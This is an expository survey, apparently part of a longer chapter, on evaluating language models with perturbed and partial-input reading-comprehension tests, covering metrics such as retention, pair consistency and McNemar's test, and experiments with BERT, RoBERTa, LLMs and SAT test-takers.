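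Even tiny edits can accidentally change a text's meaning. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, imitated careless French typing on seven tests, including Belebele, by dropping accents and apostrophes and adding typos. Dropping the apostrophe turns "d'eux" ("of them") into "deux" ("two"), and dropping the accent turns "où" ("where") into "ou" ("or"), so the researchers ruled out such edits in advance. Two LLMs then checked all 4,200 items and their variants. Three people who knew French well checked 236 items, including every item that one of the LLMs had failed or not properly assessed, and the researchers replaced four.

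Someone also has to recheck the answer key, even after edits meant to preserve meaning, because rewording can invalidate it. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had an LLM replace words with synonyms in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The average accuracy of 23 models fell by 7.7 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points when only the sentence structure changed. They conclude that models depend heavily on surface wording. But in their own example, the LLM changed the psychologist Abraham Maslow's "hierarchy of needs" to "ladder of necessities", despite instructions to keep technical terms. A psychology student might hesitate over that option too. Unless people take the reworded test, nobody can say how much of the 7.7-point drop reflects a weakness of the models.

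An edit should also change one thing only. If the swap of "bakery" and "café" came with a longer wording of option A, a model that favors long options would switch to A for the wrong reason. Small edits prevent this by changing the right answer while leaving the item's surface cues in place, so a model that relies on those cues keeps giving the old answer. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, propose using such edits to build contrast sets, each made up of an original item and near-copies that have a different right answer. They want the creators of a dataset to write these by hand, because software that could reliably change the right answer would already have to be able to do the task. For many of the tests they tried, writing roughly 1,000 altered items took about a week of one person's work.

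Gardner and colleagues also advise against looking at a model's answers while writing the edits. If researchers keep only the variants that one model gets wrong, that model will look worse than other models, partly because the set will include questions it missed by chance as well as ones that expose real weaknesses.

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect by selecting items rather than editing them. They discarded the items that simple classifiers, built on one model's internal representations, could solve, and tested 18 models on the rest. Using a stronger model for the selection generally made the test harder for all 18, but that model typically dropped several places in the ranking and never rose. Human annotators also agreed less often on the remaining items, so the ranking depended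 on the questions with the most doubtful answers. Most of the 18 models were encoders, but the same logic applies to a test built to defeat a particular LLM.

### Drops and retention

Let *s*_clean be the accuracy on the original test, *s*_pert the accuracy on the perturbed test and *c* the chance level. Researchers report the loss in three ways:

- Absolute drop = *s*_clean − *s*_pert, in percentage points
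- Relative drop = 100(*s*_clean − *s*_pert)/*s*_clean
- Retention *R* = 100(*s*_pert − *c*)/(*s*_clean − *c*)

Retention is the share of its above-chance accuracy that a model keeps. It can be much lower than the drop in raw accuracy suggests. On one of the altered versions of RACE made by Si and colleagues, BERT fell from 68.5% to 25.5%, an absolute drop of 43 points and a relative drop of 63%. BERT kept more than a third of its raw accuracy, but guessing gives 25%, so its retention is 100 × 0.5/43.5, or about 1%.

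Applying the formula to Shah and colleagues' results gives RoBERTa a retention of 73% on ARISTO without the passage (assuming four options per question) and 40% on RACE. The ideal retention is 100% for meaning-preserving edits, 0% for meaning-destroying edits, and 100% for meaning-changing edits, which are scored against the new key. On meaning-changing edits, a model that ignores the edit can fall below zero. For example, a model with 85% accuracy that repeated all its old answers would be right on about 5% of the altered items, where an old mistake happened to match the new key, so its retention would be −33%.

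Retention also makes it easier to compare strong and weak models. Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points on reworded MMLU questions and concluded that they were less robust on this test. Their figures for Meta's Llama models, with the other measures added, show why that conclusion is doubtful:

| Model | Original (%) | Reworded (%) | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Retention |
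|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.7 | 24.8 | 0.9 | 4% | not meaningful |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0 | 51.0 | 7.0 | 12% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 54.7 | 8.1 | 13% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4 | 71.1 | 9.3 | 12% | 83% |

Larger models lose more points, but the largest model keeps the largest share of its original margin above chance. The smallest model's score barely fell because it was already near chance on the original test. Its retention would be −29%, which is meaningless because the formula divides by a number close to zero. Retention is only useful for models that score clearly above chance on the original test.

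### Pair consistency

Pair consistency is the share of original-and-variant pairs in which the model gets both items right. It shows whether the model got the same items right both times, which separate accuracy figures for the originals and variants don't show.

If a model scores 90% on the originals and 90% on the variants, its pair consistency must be between 80% and 90%. It is 90% if the model's mistakes on both sets fall in the same pairs, and 80% if no pair contains two mistakes, because 20% of the pairs then contain one. If the mistakes are independent, it is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. Blind guessing among four options gives 1/4 × 1/4, or 1 in 16.

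Consistency is most informative for edits that change the meaning of an item and therefore its correct answer. A model that gives the same answer before and after such an edit can't get both versions right. It might still average 50% across originals and variants, twice the chance rate on a four-option test, but its pair consistency would be zero.

Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, warn against interpreting consistency without considering accuracy. They compared two models that Gardner and colleagues had tested on contrast sets, one for grammatical analysis and one for a reading test called ROPES. The models had almost the same pair consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but the grammar model's accuracy was 55.3% and the reading model's was 40.1%. If each model's mistakes had been independent, consistency would have been about 31% for the grammar model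 and 16% for the reading model, so the grammar model was much less consistent than its accuracy would suggest.

Johnson and Marasović express this as relative consistency, the probability that an equally accurate model with randomly scattered mistakes would be no more consistent. It was close to 0% for the grammar model and 97.8% for the reading model. The calculation treats all items as equally hard, but a passage can make both versions of an item harder or easier, which raises consistency. A value slightly above the random figure is therefore only weak evidence.

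### Sampling error and paired tests

A test contains only some of the questions its writers could have asked, so part of any score is luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting a standard error with every score. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that scores 90% on 1,000 such items has a standard error of 0.95 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 1.9 points on either side of the score.

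For a perturbed test set, there is a better method than comparing two scores with separate error bars. Suppose that a model scores 90% on 1,000 original items and 88% on their variants, with these results:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 870 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 90 |

Both scores come from the same items apart from the edit, and the outcome did not change on 960 of them, so the comparison depends only on the other 40. If the edit made no difference, a change from right to wrong would be as likely as a change from wrong to right, and a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10 would happen only about 0.2% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which Kostić and colleagues used for each of their models. The standard error of the paired difference is 0.63 points. If the two scores came from unrelated sets of items, it would be 1.4 points, and a drop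 of 2 points could easily be chance.

Pairing works because hard items tend to be hard in both versions, so the effect of which items were sampled largely cancels out. With pairing, the size of a drop alone doesn't determine whether it is statistically significant. In the French experiments of Yu and colleagues, the heavier edits lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-14B by 1.31 points and that of Gemma-3-4B by 1.34 points. Only Qwen's drop was significant, presumably because more of Gemma's answers changed, both from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

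A model that misreads a passage may miss every question on it, so five questions on one passage can carry less information than five on different passages. Miller's correction adds up how far the results within each passage move together. For Anthropic models, this raised the standard error by 10% on the high-school part of RACE but tripled it on DROP, another reading test, which has about 16 questions per passage. Yu and colleagues instead drew whole groups of related items at random 10,000 times, recalculated the drop in score each time and looked at the spread. Standard-error formulas are less reliable on small tests, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual error bars for fewer than a few hundred items.

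An LLM can also answer the same question differently on two runs, so some answers would flip without any edit. Running the original test twice shows how many. Miller suggests averaging several answers per item or, if they are available, using the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. Miller advises against turning down the setting that controls randomness, because this can change the model's behavior and may make the score less precise.

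### When a model drifts towards one answer

Unusual input can make an LLM favor one letter or label regardless of the item's content. If it answers A to everything and the right answers are spread evenly over four letters, it scores 25%. This can look like a total loss of comprehension even when the model is still using the text, because an increased preference for A outweighs the text's effect on its answers. The problem mainly concerns LLMs, since encoders that score each option separately have no letters to favor.

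A first check is to count how often the model gives its most frequent answer on the original and the perturbed test. If the developer provides the scores that the model assigns to each option, centering can remove the preference. One takes the average score of each letter over all items in the perturbed set and subtracts it before picking the highest. For an item whose right answer is B, this might look as follows:

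| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on this item | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Average score over all items | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Centered score | 0.4 | 1.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The raw answer is A. The centered answer is B, because the model gives A a high score on nearly every item, but its score for B is unusually high on this one. The calculation doesn't use the answer key.

Centering can change retention substantially. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) removed all nouns from a natural language inference test, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retention was 22% by its raw answers and 49% after centering.

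Centering assumes that the right answers are spread fairly evenly across the options. If A were right more often, part of the model's preference for A would be justified, and subtracting it would discard useful information. Raw accuracy is the better guide to how reliable the model is in use, because someone who asks it a single question gets the uncorrected answer, including any drift. Centered accuracy better measures how much information about the right answer the model still extracts from a damaged text.

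## Answering without the passage or the question

Doing well on a reading test should require reading the text. A partial-input test checks this by withholding the passage, the question or both, and comparing the model's accuracy with chance. A score clearly above chance means the rest of the item contains information about the right answer and the model can use it. The score doesn't show whether the model relies on that information when it has the whole item, since a reader who could guess an answer may still look it up.

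Researchers can withhold the text during testing alone or during training as well. Shah and colleagues trained RoBERTa on complete RACE items and removed the passages only for testing. Its score may understate how much the questions and options reveal about the answers, because the model had never been trained on items without passages. If researchers also remove the passages from the training items, the model can learn any cues that remain. That gives a better measure of the items, but the score describes a model nobody would use in practice. LLMs need no special training for the test, so researchers leave the passage or question out of the prompt.

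A low score without the passage or the question is weak evidence that the items are sound. Shah and colleagues trained RoBERTa to reject blank inputs, and it then scored below chance without passages, even though the questions and options contained the same clues to the answers as before.

### Encoders and older networks without passages

Kaushik and Lipton (2018) pointed out in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* that researchers had published hundreds of papers competing for the top scores on reading tests while basic questions about the tests' difficulty remained open. They trained models on five reading datasets, giving them only the question or only the passage. One was bAbI, a collection of very simple software-generated stories. Ho and colleagues report that on bAbI's task 18, which asks about the sizes of objects, a question-only model scored 91%, compared with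 93% for the best model given both the question and the passage. This is probably because the answers, such as whether a chocolate fits into a suitcase, are the same regardless of the story.

In *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension*, Liusie, Raina and Gales (2022) trained the encoder ELECTRA-large twice on each of three multiple-choice datasets, once with passages and once without. The datasets included RACE++, an enlarged version of RACE, and CosmosQA, which tests common sense about short texts. Every item had four options.

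| Dataset | With passage (%) | Without passage (%) | Share of above-chance accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 85.0 | 57.3 | 54% |
| CosmosQA | 84.5 | 68.5 | 73% |
| ReClor | 69.8 | 51.8 | 60% |

The last column applies the retention formula to two separately trained models, so it reflects the datasets more than either model. On all three datasets, more than half of the encoder's improvement over guessing was possible without reading a passage.

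These figures could reflect the habits of particular test writers or knowledge that is useful on any test. To find out which, Liusie and colleagues tested each passage-free model on the other datasets. The one trained on RACE++ scored 54.0% on CosmosQA, whose questions come from different writers. Quirks of RACE++ are unlikely to explain that score, and Liusie and colleagues conclude that the model had learned something more general, which they call world knowledge. Their evidence is weaker for ReClor. The passage-free model trained on ReClor scored 51.8% on ReClor but only 31.3% on RACE++ and 33.1% on CosmosQA, and the one trained on RACE++ scored 34.8% on ReClor. Much of the 51.8% may therefore come from patterns specific to ReClor. But the ReClor model's low scores on the other datasets may also reflect limited training data, since ReClor has fewer than 5,000 training items and a model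 trained on it did poorly on other datasets even with passages.

*Possible Stories* (2022) lists words and phrases in the options of CosmosQA that are statistically linked to whether an option is right, including "enjoy", "life", "or" and "none of the above choice". To avoid such cues, the paper's own dataset has several questions for the same set of options, so that an option that is right for one question is wrong for another. The encoder DeBERTa-large, trained either without the question or with only the options, did worse on this dataset than on RACE, CosmosQA and a third reading test. It still did fairly well without the passage, presumably because the question and common sense often narrow down the answer.

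### The effective number of options

An average over a whole dataset doesn't show which items can be answered without the passage, so Liusie and colleagues measured how far a model can narrow down each item's options without seeing the passage. In one of their examples, from RACE++, a passage about what several friends like to wear mentions Mina's sister Emma. The question asks for the name of Mina's sister, and the options are Sue, Emma, Jenny and David. Without the passage, a reader can rule out David, because it is traditionally a man's name.

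The measure starts from the probability *p* that the model assigns to each option. The entropy of these probabilities, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, expresses the model's uncertainty in bits. The effective number of options is then *N* = 2ᴴ. It ranges from 1, when the model is certain, to 4, when it considers all four options equally likely. These invented probabilities show how it works for Mina's sister:

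| State of the model | Sue | Emma | Jenny | David | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| Doubts David | 32% | 32% | 32% | 4% | 3.4 |
| Rules out David | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | 3.0 |
| Fairly sure of Emma | 5% | 85% | 5% | 5% | 1.8 |

Ruling out David raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%, so a model that understood nothing would average 33% on a test where every item had one such distractor.

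A model with a low *N* is confident but may still be wrong. A model that gave Sue 85% would also have an *N* of 1.8. After correcting the probabilities for slight overconfidence, Liusie and colleagues found that the passage-free model's accuracy on RACE++ fell steadily as *N* rose, so its more confident answers were more often right. *N* was close to 1 for many questions. For others it was between 2 and 3, which suggests that the model had eliminated one or two weak distractors.

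Liusie and colleagues also estimated how much information the passage adds by subtracting the entropy with the passage from the entropy without it. If a model rules out only David without the passage, finds the other three options equally likely, and becomes certain of Emma after processing the passage, the passage has supplied log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, out of a possible 2. For a small fraction of questions the figure was negative, meaning the passage made the answer less certain, and the model without the passage did badly on these. They attribute this to passages that conflict with what is usually true, which would make these questions useful for testing whether a model reads.

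Three graduate students then answered selected questions without the passages. They got 92% right on the 100 questions with the lowest *N* and 32% on the 100 with the highest, while the model scored 99% and 24%. Reading the passage raised the students' accuracy by about 70 points on the 50 questions where the passage was estimated to matter most, and by about 25 points on the 50 where it was estimated to matter least. The students, like the model, could use the most obvious clues to the answers, although twelve-year-olds learning English might have found it harder. These questions are the extremes of a test set of 5,642, so the results don't show how people would do on the whole test without passages.

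### People who took the SAT without the passages

Psychologists had found the same weakness in exams for people long before. *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) reports two experiments in which 197 college students answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, without seeing the passages. The students still scored well above chance. Those with higher verbal SAT scores did better, and questions that were hard in the normal test tended to be hard without the passages too. Katz and colleagues concluded that results on the reading task depend substantially on things other than understanding the passages.

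In 1994 Roy Freedle and Irene Kostin used 65 features of reading items to predict how hard the items were. The 46 features that described the passage accounted for much of the variation in difficulty, sometimes more than half, while the 19 that described the question accounted for little. Freedle and Kostin inferred that Katz and colleagues had exaggerated the role of factors other than the passage. Katz's group replied in *The SAT Reading Task in Question* (1995), stressing the high correlation between performance with and without the passages.

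Neither argument is conclusive. Students with strong verbal skills may be better at both reading and guessing, so the two scores would rise together even if everyone who had the passage relied on it. Difficult passages also tend to come with difficult options, so features of the passage could predict which items are hard even for someone who never sees it.

Before introducing a new version of the SAT in 1994, its publishers tested whether students could answer the reading questions without the passages. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, acknowledge that people can answer some questions this way even on carefully constructed tests. According to Education Week (1994), they gave questions without passages to 350 high school juniors and compared the results with those of 10,000 students who had taken the complete test. The juniors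 scored above chance but below the students who had the passages, by up to 21 percentage points on single items. Some juniors looked for answers that agreed with the other questions on the same passage, or worked out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set of questions.

These strategies depend on students seeing all the questions about a passage together, since each question may reveal something about the text. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, Freedle and Kostin (1996) reanalyzed the earlier studies with this effect in mind. Most experiments give a model one item at a time, so its passage-free score isn't directly comparable with a student's.

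The criticism continued with the new SAT. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without the Passages on the SAT–I* describes a trial of two parallel forms in which people again scored much better than chance without the passages. By its analysis, more than 60% of the items were flawed.

### LLMs that see only the options

Most experiments of this kind with LLMs use tests that have no passage, such as MMLU and ARC (a set of school science questions). Showing a model only the options removes the question but no reading material, so the results apply to reading tests only by analogy.

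Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) prompts with the answer choices but no question. Each prompt began with between 5 and 25 solved examples. In 11 of 12 cases on ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag, the models beat the majority baseline, which is the score for always choosing the letter that is most often right. LLaMA-2 did best, with 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline. HellaSwag is a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a text. It is easy to answer this way because people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may reveal the answer.

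The researchers then tested three explanations:

- **Memorization.** They showed the question but made the options useless, for example by replacing all four with the right answer. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could then beat the baseline, and none did so by more than a whisker. This rules out exact recall as the main explanation, but not a memory of the items that doesn't include the letter.
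- **Cues in single options.** They asked the models to label each option as true or false without seeing the others. If a model labeled two options as true and one of them was right, it earned half a point, the same as a blind guess between the two. On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they saw all the options together, so they must have compared them. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with one option at a time.
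- **Guessing the question.** They had the models write a question that would fit the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as answering from the options directly. In 43 cases on ARC, LLaMA-2 picked the right answer and had written a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of them, or 18 cases, its question had the same meaning as the original.

Newer models do better. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 LLMs, without solved examples, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. All 12 scored well above chance from the options alone, with GPT-5 reaching 55.7% on ARC. A test-taker who knew the answers to about 41% of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would score about the same.

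Writing out reasoning first significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they didn't. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer brought only slight further gains. When "I don't know" was one of the options, GPT-5 Mini's score on ARC dropped from 52.9% to 48.5%, still far above chance, so the models weren't simply guessing because the prompt forced them to.

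The reasoning also suggests how the models chose their answers. One researcher classified the strategies in 180 reasoning traces on ARC from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and a Qwen3 model, and a second checked 20 of them, with 93% agreement. The models recalled facts about the options, ruled out options that were false on their own, described what the options had in common, and guessed the missing question. They also used shallow cues, as in one trace where the model preferred 1.5 to the other numbers because it was the "messiest".

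On ARC, traces that used shallow cues had about half the odds of ending in the right answer, other things being equal. No other strategy clearly predicted success or failure, and on MMLU none did. Guessing the question correctly seems to matter much more. When a model guessed a question and got the answer right, its question matched the original in meaning 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU, compared with 9% and 13% when it got the answer wrong.

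A written trace may not reflect what determined the answer, so Balepur and colleagues checked the traces. In more than 90% of cases, GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had chosen. When the researchers planted an oddity in the options, such as a duplicate of the right answer, the models either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity. These checks make the traces usable as evidence, but they can't exclude a hidden influence such as a half-remembered test item. None of the guessed questions matched an original word for word, which makes simple recall less likely.

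*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* (2025) extends the test to reading comprehension by removing both the passage and the question from five multiple-choice benchmarks. Given only the options and no solved examples, closed LLMs consistently beat the majority baselines. They scored about as well when told to eliminate options one by one, or to imagine a passage that would make an option right, as when they answered directly. The researchers take this as a sign of real reasoning rather than shallow cues alone. That inference is shaky, because a model could follow the same surface cue in the options under all three methods, and the scores would then be similar anyway.

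### A flaw in the test or a skill of the model?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger argue that answering correctly without the question often requires abilities the test is meant to measure, although many researchers treat such success as evidence of a faulty dataset. For example, a model that picks the only true statement out of four about animals has used its knowledge of biology. If it also infers the question, it has reasoned from incomplete evidence, as a well-prepared student might.

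*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tests items for shortcuts by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer from the options alone and guess the question. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the majority answer is right and the guessed question differs in meaning from the real one. GPT-5, acting as judge, agreed with human annotators on 82% of a validation set.

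On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of the questions correctly from the options alone, but only 6% of the items counted as having a shortcut under the rule. The share was 31% for HellaSwag and 12% for MMLU. When given the question as well, ten LLMs were overall no more accurate on items with shortcuts than on the others, and removing those items did not change the ranking of the ten models.

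One weakness of the procedure is that a model might reconstruct a question because the item was in its training data. The procedure would then count that item as free of shortcuts. Such exposure is a realistic possibility, since Balepur and colleagues found 45% of their MMLU sample online.

A bigger problem with applying the defense to reading tests is that their answers are supposed to come from the passage. In a science test, choosing the only true statement about animals demonstrates some of the knowledge being tested. In the item about Alice's letter, a clever reader could infer from the options alone that someone had refused a letter, and that "She already knew what it said" is the kind of surprising reason that would make a story worth telling. That reasoning would be impressive, but the reader would still know nothing about Tom or the signs on the envelope.

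A model can show a real ability by answering correctly from the options alone, and the item can still be a bad test of reading. This is also the most sensible way to interpret the SAT studies, in which students with better verbal skills were better at answering without the passages. They used a worthwhile ability, but not the one the questions were supposed to measure.

Rewriting an option can remove a shallow cue. One ARC question asks which object would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, meaning one that gives off heat. The options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the right answer, because it was the only option that doesn't belong in a kitchen. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, so the item is as answerable as before for anyone who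 can see the question. Still without the question, Gemini then picked the glass bottle as the odd one out and got the item wrong. This single case illustrates how a test writer could repair an item, but not how many items could be repaired this easily.

### Whether the best models owe their rank to the options

If some models were much better than others at guessing answers from the options alone, a leaderboard might rank models by that skill instead of by knowledge. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with a contrast set in which the options alone don't reveal the answer. Each pair of questions has the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but the first option is correct for one question and the second is correct for the other.

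They used a program to search 7,611 questions from six existing science and common-sense datasets for pairs in which each question's right answer was close in meaning to one of the other's distractors. The program kept as many pairs as possible without using a question twice, which gave 820 questions with two options each. Three doctoral students compared 50 of these questions with randomly paired ones and found the distractors in the matched questions significantly more plausible.

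Balepur and Rudinger ranked 12 LLMs by accuracy on the original questions and again on the contrast set, showing the question both times. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one reverses the other. Tau was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten, which means that only about four and three of the 66 pairs of models, respectively, changed order. A model that owed its rank to the options would be expected to drop far on the contrast set, and none did.

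The test provides less information about the scores themselves. If all 12 models gained about the same number of points from cues in the options, their ranking would stay the same, but every score on the original test would be too high.

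## Scrambled text and missing words

Withholding a passage removes both its words and its meaning. Other edits destroy the meaning but keep many or all of the words, either by shuffling them or by deleting every word of one kind. If a model can still answer correctly after such an edit when people can't, it must be using something other than the meaning of the sentences, perhaps keywords that appear in both the passage and the right option.

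The argument assumes that people can't answer the questions and that the model can't restore the original text. Nobody could restore the shuffled passage about Lena's breakfast, because its words fit two different stories, but most sentences are easier to restore. For example, "Letter the back Alice handed" has only one sensible reading.

### BERT and unreadable passages

In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran two kinds of experiment with the large version of BERT. In the first, they shuffled all the words in every training passage, or removed the passages altogether, but left the test items intact. A person could learn nothing about reading from such training items, so they expected a model that had to learn to read to do poorly.

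In the second, they trained BERT normally and added unreadable text to the test items. One attack shuffled the words of the question together with those of its distractors and appended the result to the passage. In one story, the narrator wakes up at 7:00, and the options are "seven o'clock" and "9:00 am". The added string was "time in they 00 the wake What am morning up: 9?". The string is meaningless, so the correct answer is still "seven o'clock".

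The table gives accuracy, with retention in brackets.

| Dataset (chance level) | Normal | Trained on shuffled passages | Trained without passages | Shuffled string added to test passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE, high-school part (25%) | 64.7 | 56.6 (80%) | 51.5 (67%) | 34.5 (24%) |
| RACE, middle-school part (25%) | 75.6 | 63.2 (75%) | 48.1 (46%) | 41.0 (32%) |
| MCTest (25%) | 69.3 | 50.8 (58%) | 38.7 (31%) | 31.6 (15%) |
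| MCScript (50%) | 87.7 | 86.5 (97%) | 76.8 (71%) | 36.2 (−37%) |
| DREAM (33%) | 62.8 | 46.8 (46%) | 41.9 (29%) | 42.0 (29%) |

Si and colleagues concluded that BERT mainly learns which keywords lead to the right option, and that it doesn't need correct word order. The attack results are good evidence for the claim about keywords. On MCScript, BERT scored well below the 50% expected by chance. The attack string contained the wrong option's words, and it must have pulled BERT towards that option, because a string that only confused the model would have moved its score towards 50%.

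The training results are weaker evidence than they look. BERT had already learned much about word order from ordinary text before training on RACE, and the test passages were in normal order. It could have learned the task format from the shuffled items and then used the word order of the test passages. On the high-school part of RACE, BERT scored only about five points higher after training with shuffled passages than after training with no passages.

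Some of the attacks provide evidence against the claim that BERT ignores word order. One added the right answer to each distractor and then shuffled the words of the combined option. This raised accuracy on DREAM from 62.8% to 76.1%, whereas adding the right answer without shuffling lowered it to 47.9%. The two versions differ only in word order, so BERT must have responded to the order, probably by rejecting options that were gibberish. Accuracy rose only on DREAM, and the same attack lowered it to 50.0% on the high-school part of RACE. But in another attack, each distractor was a shuffled copy of the right answer. A model that ignored word order could only have guessed, yet BERT scored 63.6% on MCTest.

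Preferring grammatical options is neither comprehension nor keyword matching. The experiments show that shared words strongly influenced BERT's answers and that a few stray ones could mislead it, but they don't show that BERT had mostly learned to match keywords.

### How people do on scrambled text

Si and colleagues assumed that people couldn't learn from the damaged training items and wouldn't fall for the added strings. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, checked a few items by hand. Their test also fits the argument better, because they trained BERT on ordinary items and shuffled the passages only for testing. BERT's accuracy on RACE fell from 68.8% to 59.7% when they shuffled the words within each sentence, and to 51.7% when they shuffled words across the whole passage. Retention was 79% and 61%, respectively.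 On MCTest, retention under the heavier shuffle was only 35%.

They then took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and judged whether a person could still find support for the answer in the damaged passage.

| Damage to the passage | Solvable for people | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only content words left | 95% | 90% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 75% | 85% |
| Words shuffled across the passage | 30% | 75% |

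Only the last edit comes close to destroying the meaning. Words such as "the" and "of" were mostly dispensable, as was word order within a sentence. The gap in the last row is smaller than it seems. Someone who could solve 30% of the questions and guessed at the rest would get about 48% right, which is five or six questions fewer than BERT. BERT also had an advantage because it had answered all 20 correctly before the edit.

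In a larger study of word order, *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) made 100 shuffled versions of each sentence pair in MNLI. MNLI is a popular dataset for natural language inference, the task of judging how two sentences are logically related. For 98.7% of the pairs, RoBERTa gave the right answer to at least one version. This is weak evidence that RoBERTa ignores word order, since a model that guessed at random among the three answers would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

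When RoBERTa had judged the original pair correctly, it also judged 71% of the shuffled versions correctly, on average. Guessing would give about 33%, and a model that ignored word order completely would score 100%, so RoBERTa was closer to ignoring word order than to guessing.

Two experts in the task labeled 200 shuffled pairs. One got 58% right and the other 38%. RoBERTa got all 200 right, but only because Sinha and colleagues had chosen pairs that it labeled correctly. The experts' scores still show that people find such pairs very hard.

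The researchers also trained RoBERTa to be unsure about shuffled pairs. The share of pairs for which it got at least one shuffled version right fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs hardly changed (90.5% before, 90.8% after). As with the RoBERTa model that learned to reject blank inputs, this drop was not evidence that the model read better.

### Sentence pairs without nouns

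Deleting words is an alternative to shuffling them. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) removed all words of one class, such as nouns or verbs, from MNLI. Without nouns, BERT's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 69.8%, a retention of 72%. One pair that BERT still judged correctly read "To be sure, not all are" and "Every single is a", where a person could guess the answer, "contradiction". Other pairs, such as "In the other, the beat the" and "The are a better", give a person no basis for a guess.

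Talman and colleagues ran the same test on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had to invent second sentences that would fool a strong model. On the first of its three parts, removing nouns cut RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 43.7%, so the model kept 26% of its margin above chance. They took this as a sign that ANLI is the better test.

In a follow-up, *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2022) extended the experiment to other language tasks and found large differences between them. Without nouns, RoBERTa could still tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones 87.3% of the time, down from 94.6% with nouns included. That is unsurprising, because a word like "awful" shows the verdict without the noun. When the researchers had RoBERTa guess a missing noun in sentences that had lost their other nouns too, it was right 14.7%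 of the time, so restoring the text can explain only part of its success.

### The same test on LLMs

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated these experiments in November 2026 with eight LLMs. MNLI has been on the web for years, so these models might recognize a damaged item and recall its answer. To separate memory from surface cues, the researchers also tested the models on newly written items, some in the style of MNLI and some without its best-known cues. The table shows retention in percent.

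| Model | MNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | New items in MNLI style, no nouns | New items without cues, no nouns | New items in MNLI style, only nouns and verbs | New items without cues, only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
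| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | 38 | 50 | 42 | – | – |

The fine-tuned encoder RoBERTa, tested for comparison, kept 72% on MNLI and 24% on ANLI. Every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Size made little difference, judging by the two OLMo models. Shuffling the words had a similar effect. The six LLMs with usable answer scores kept 32% to 52% on MNLI and 2% to 26% on ANLI.

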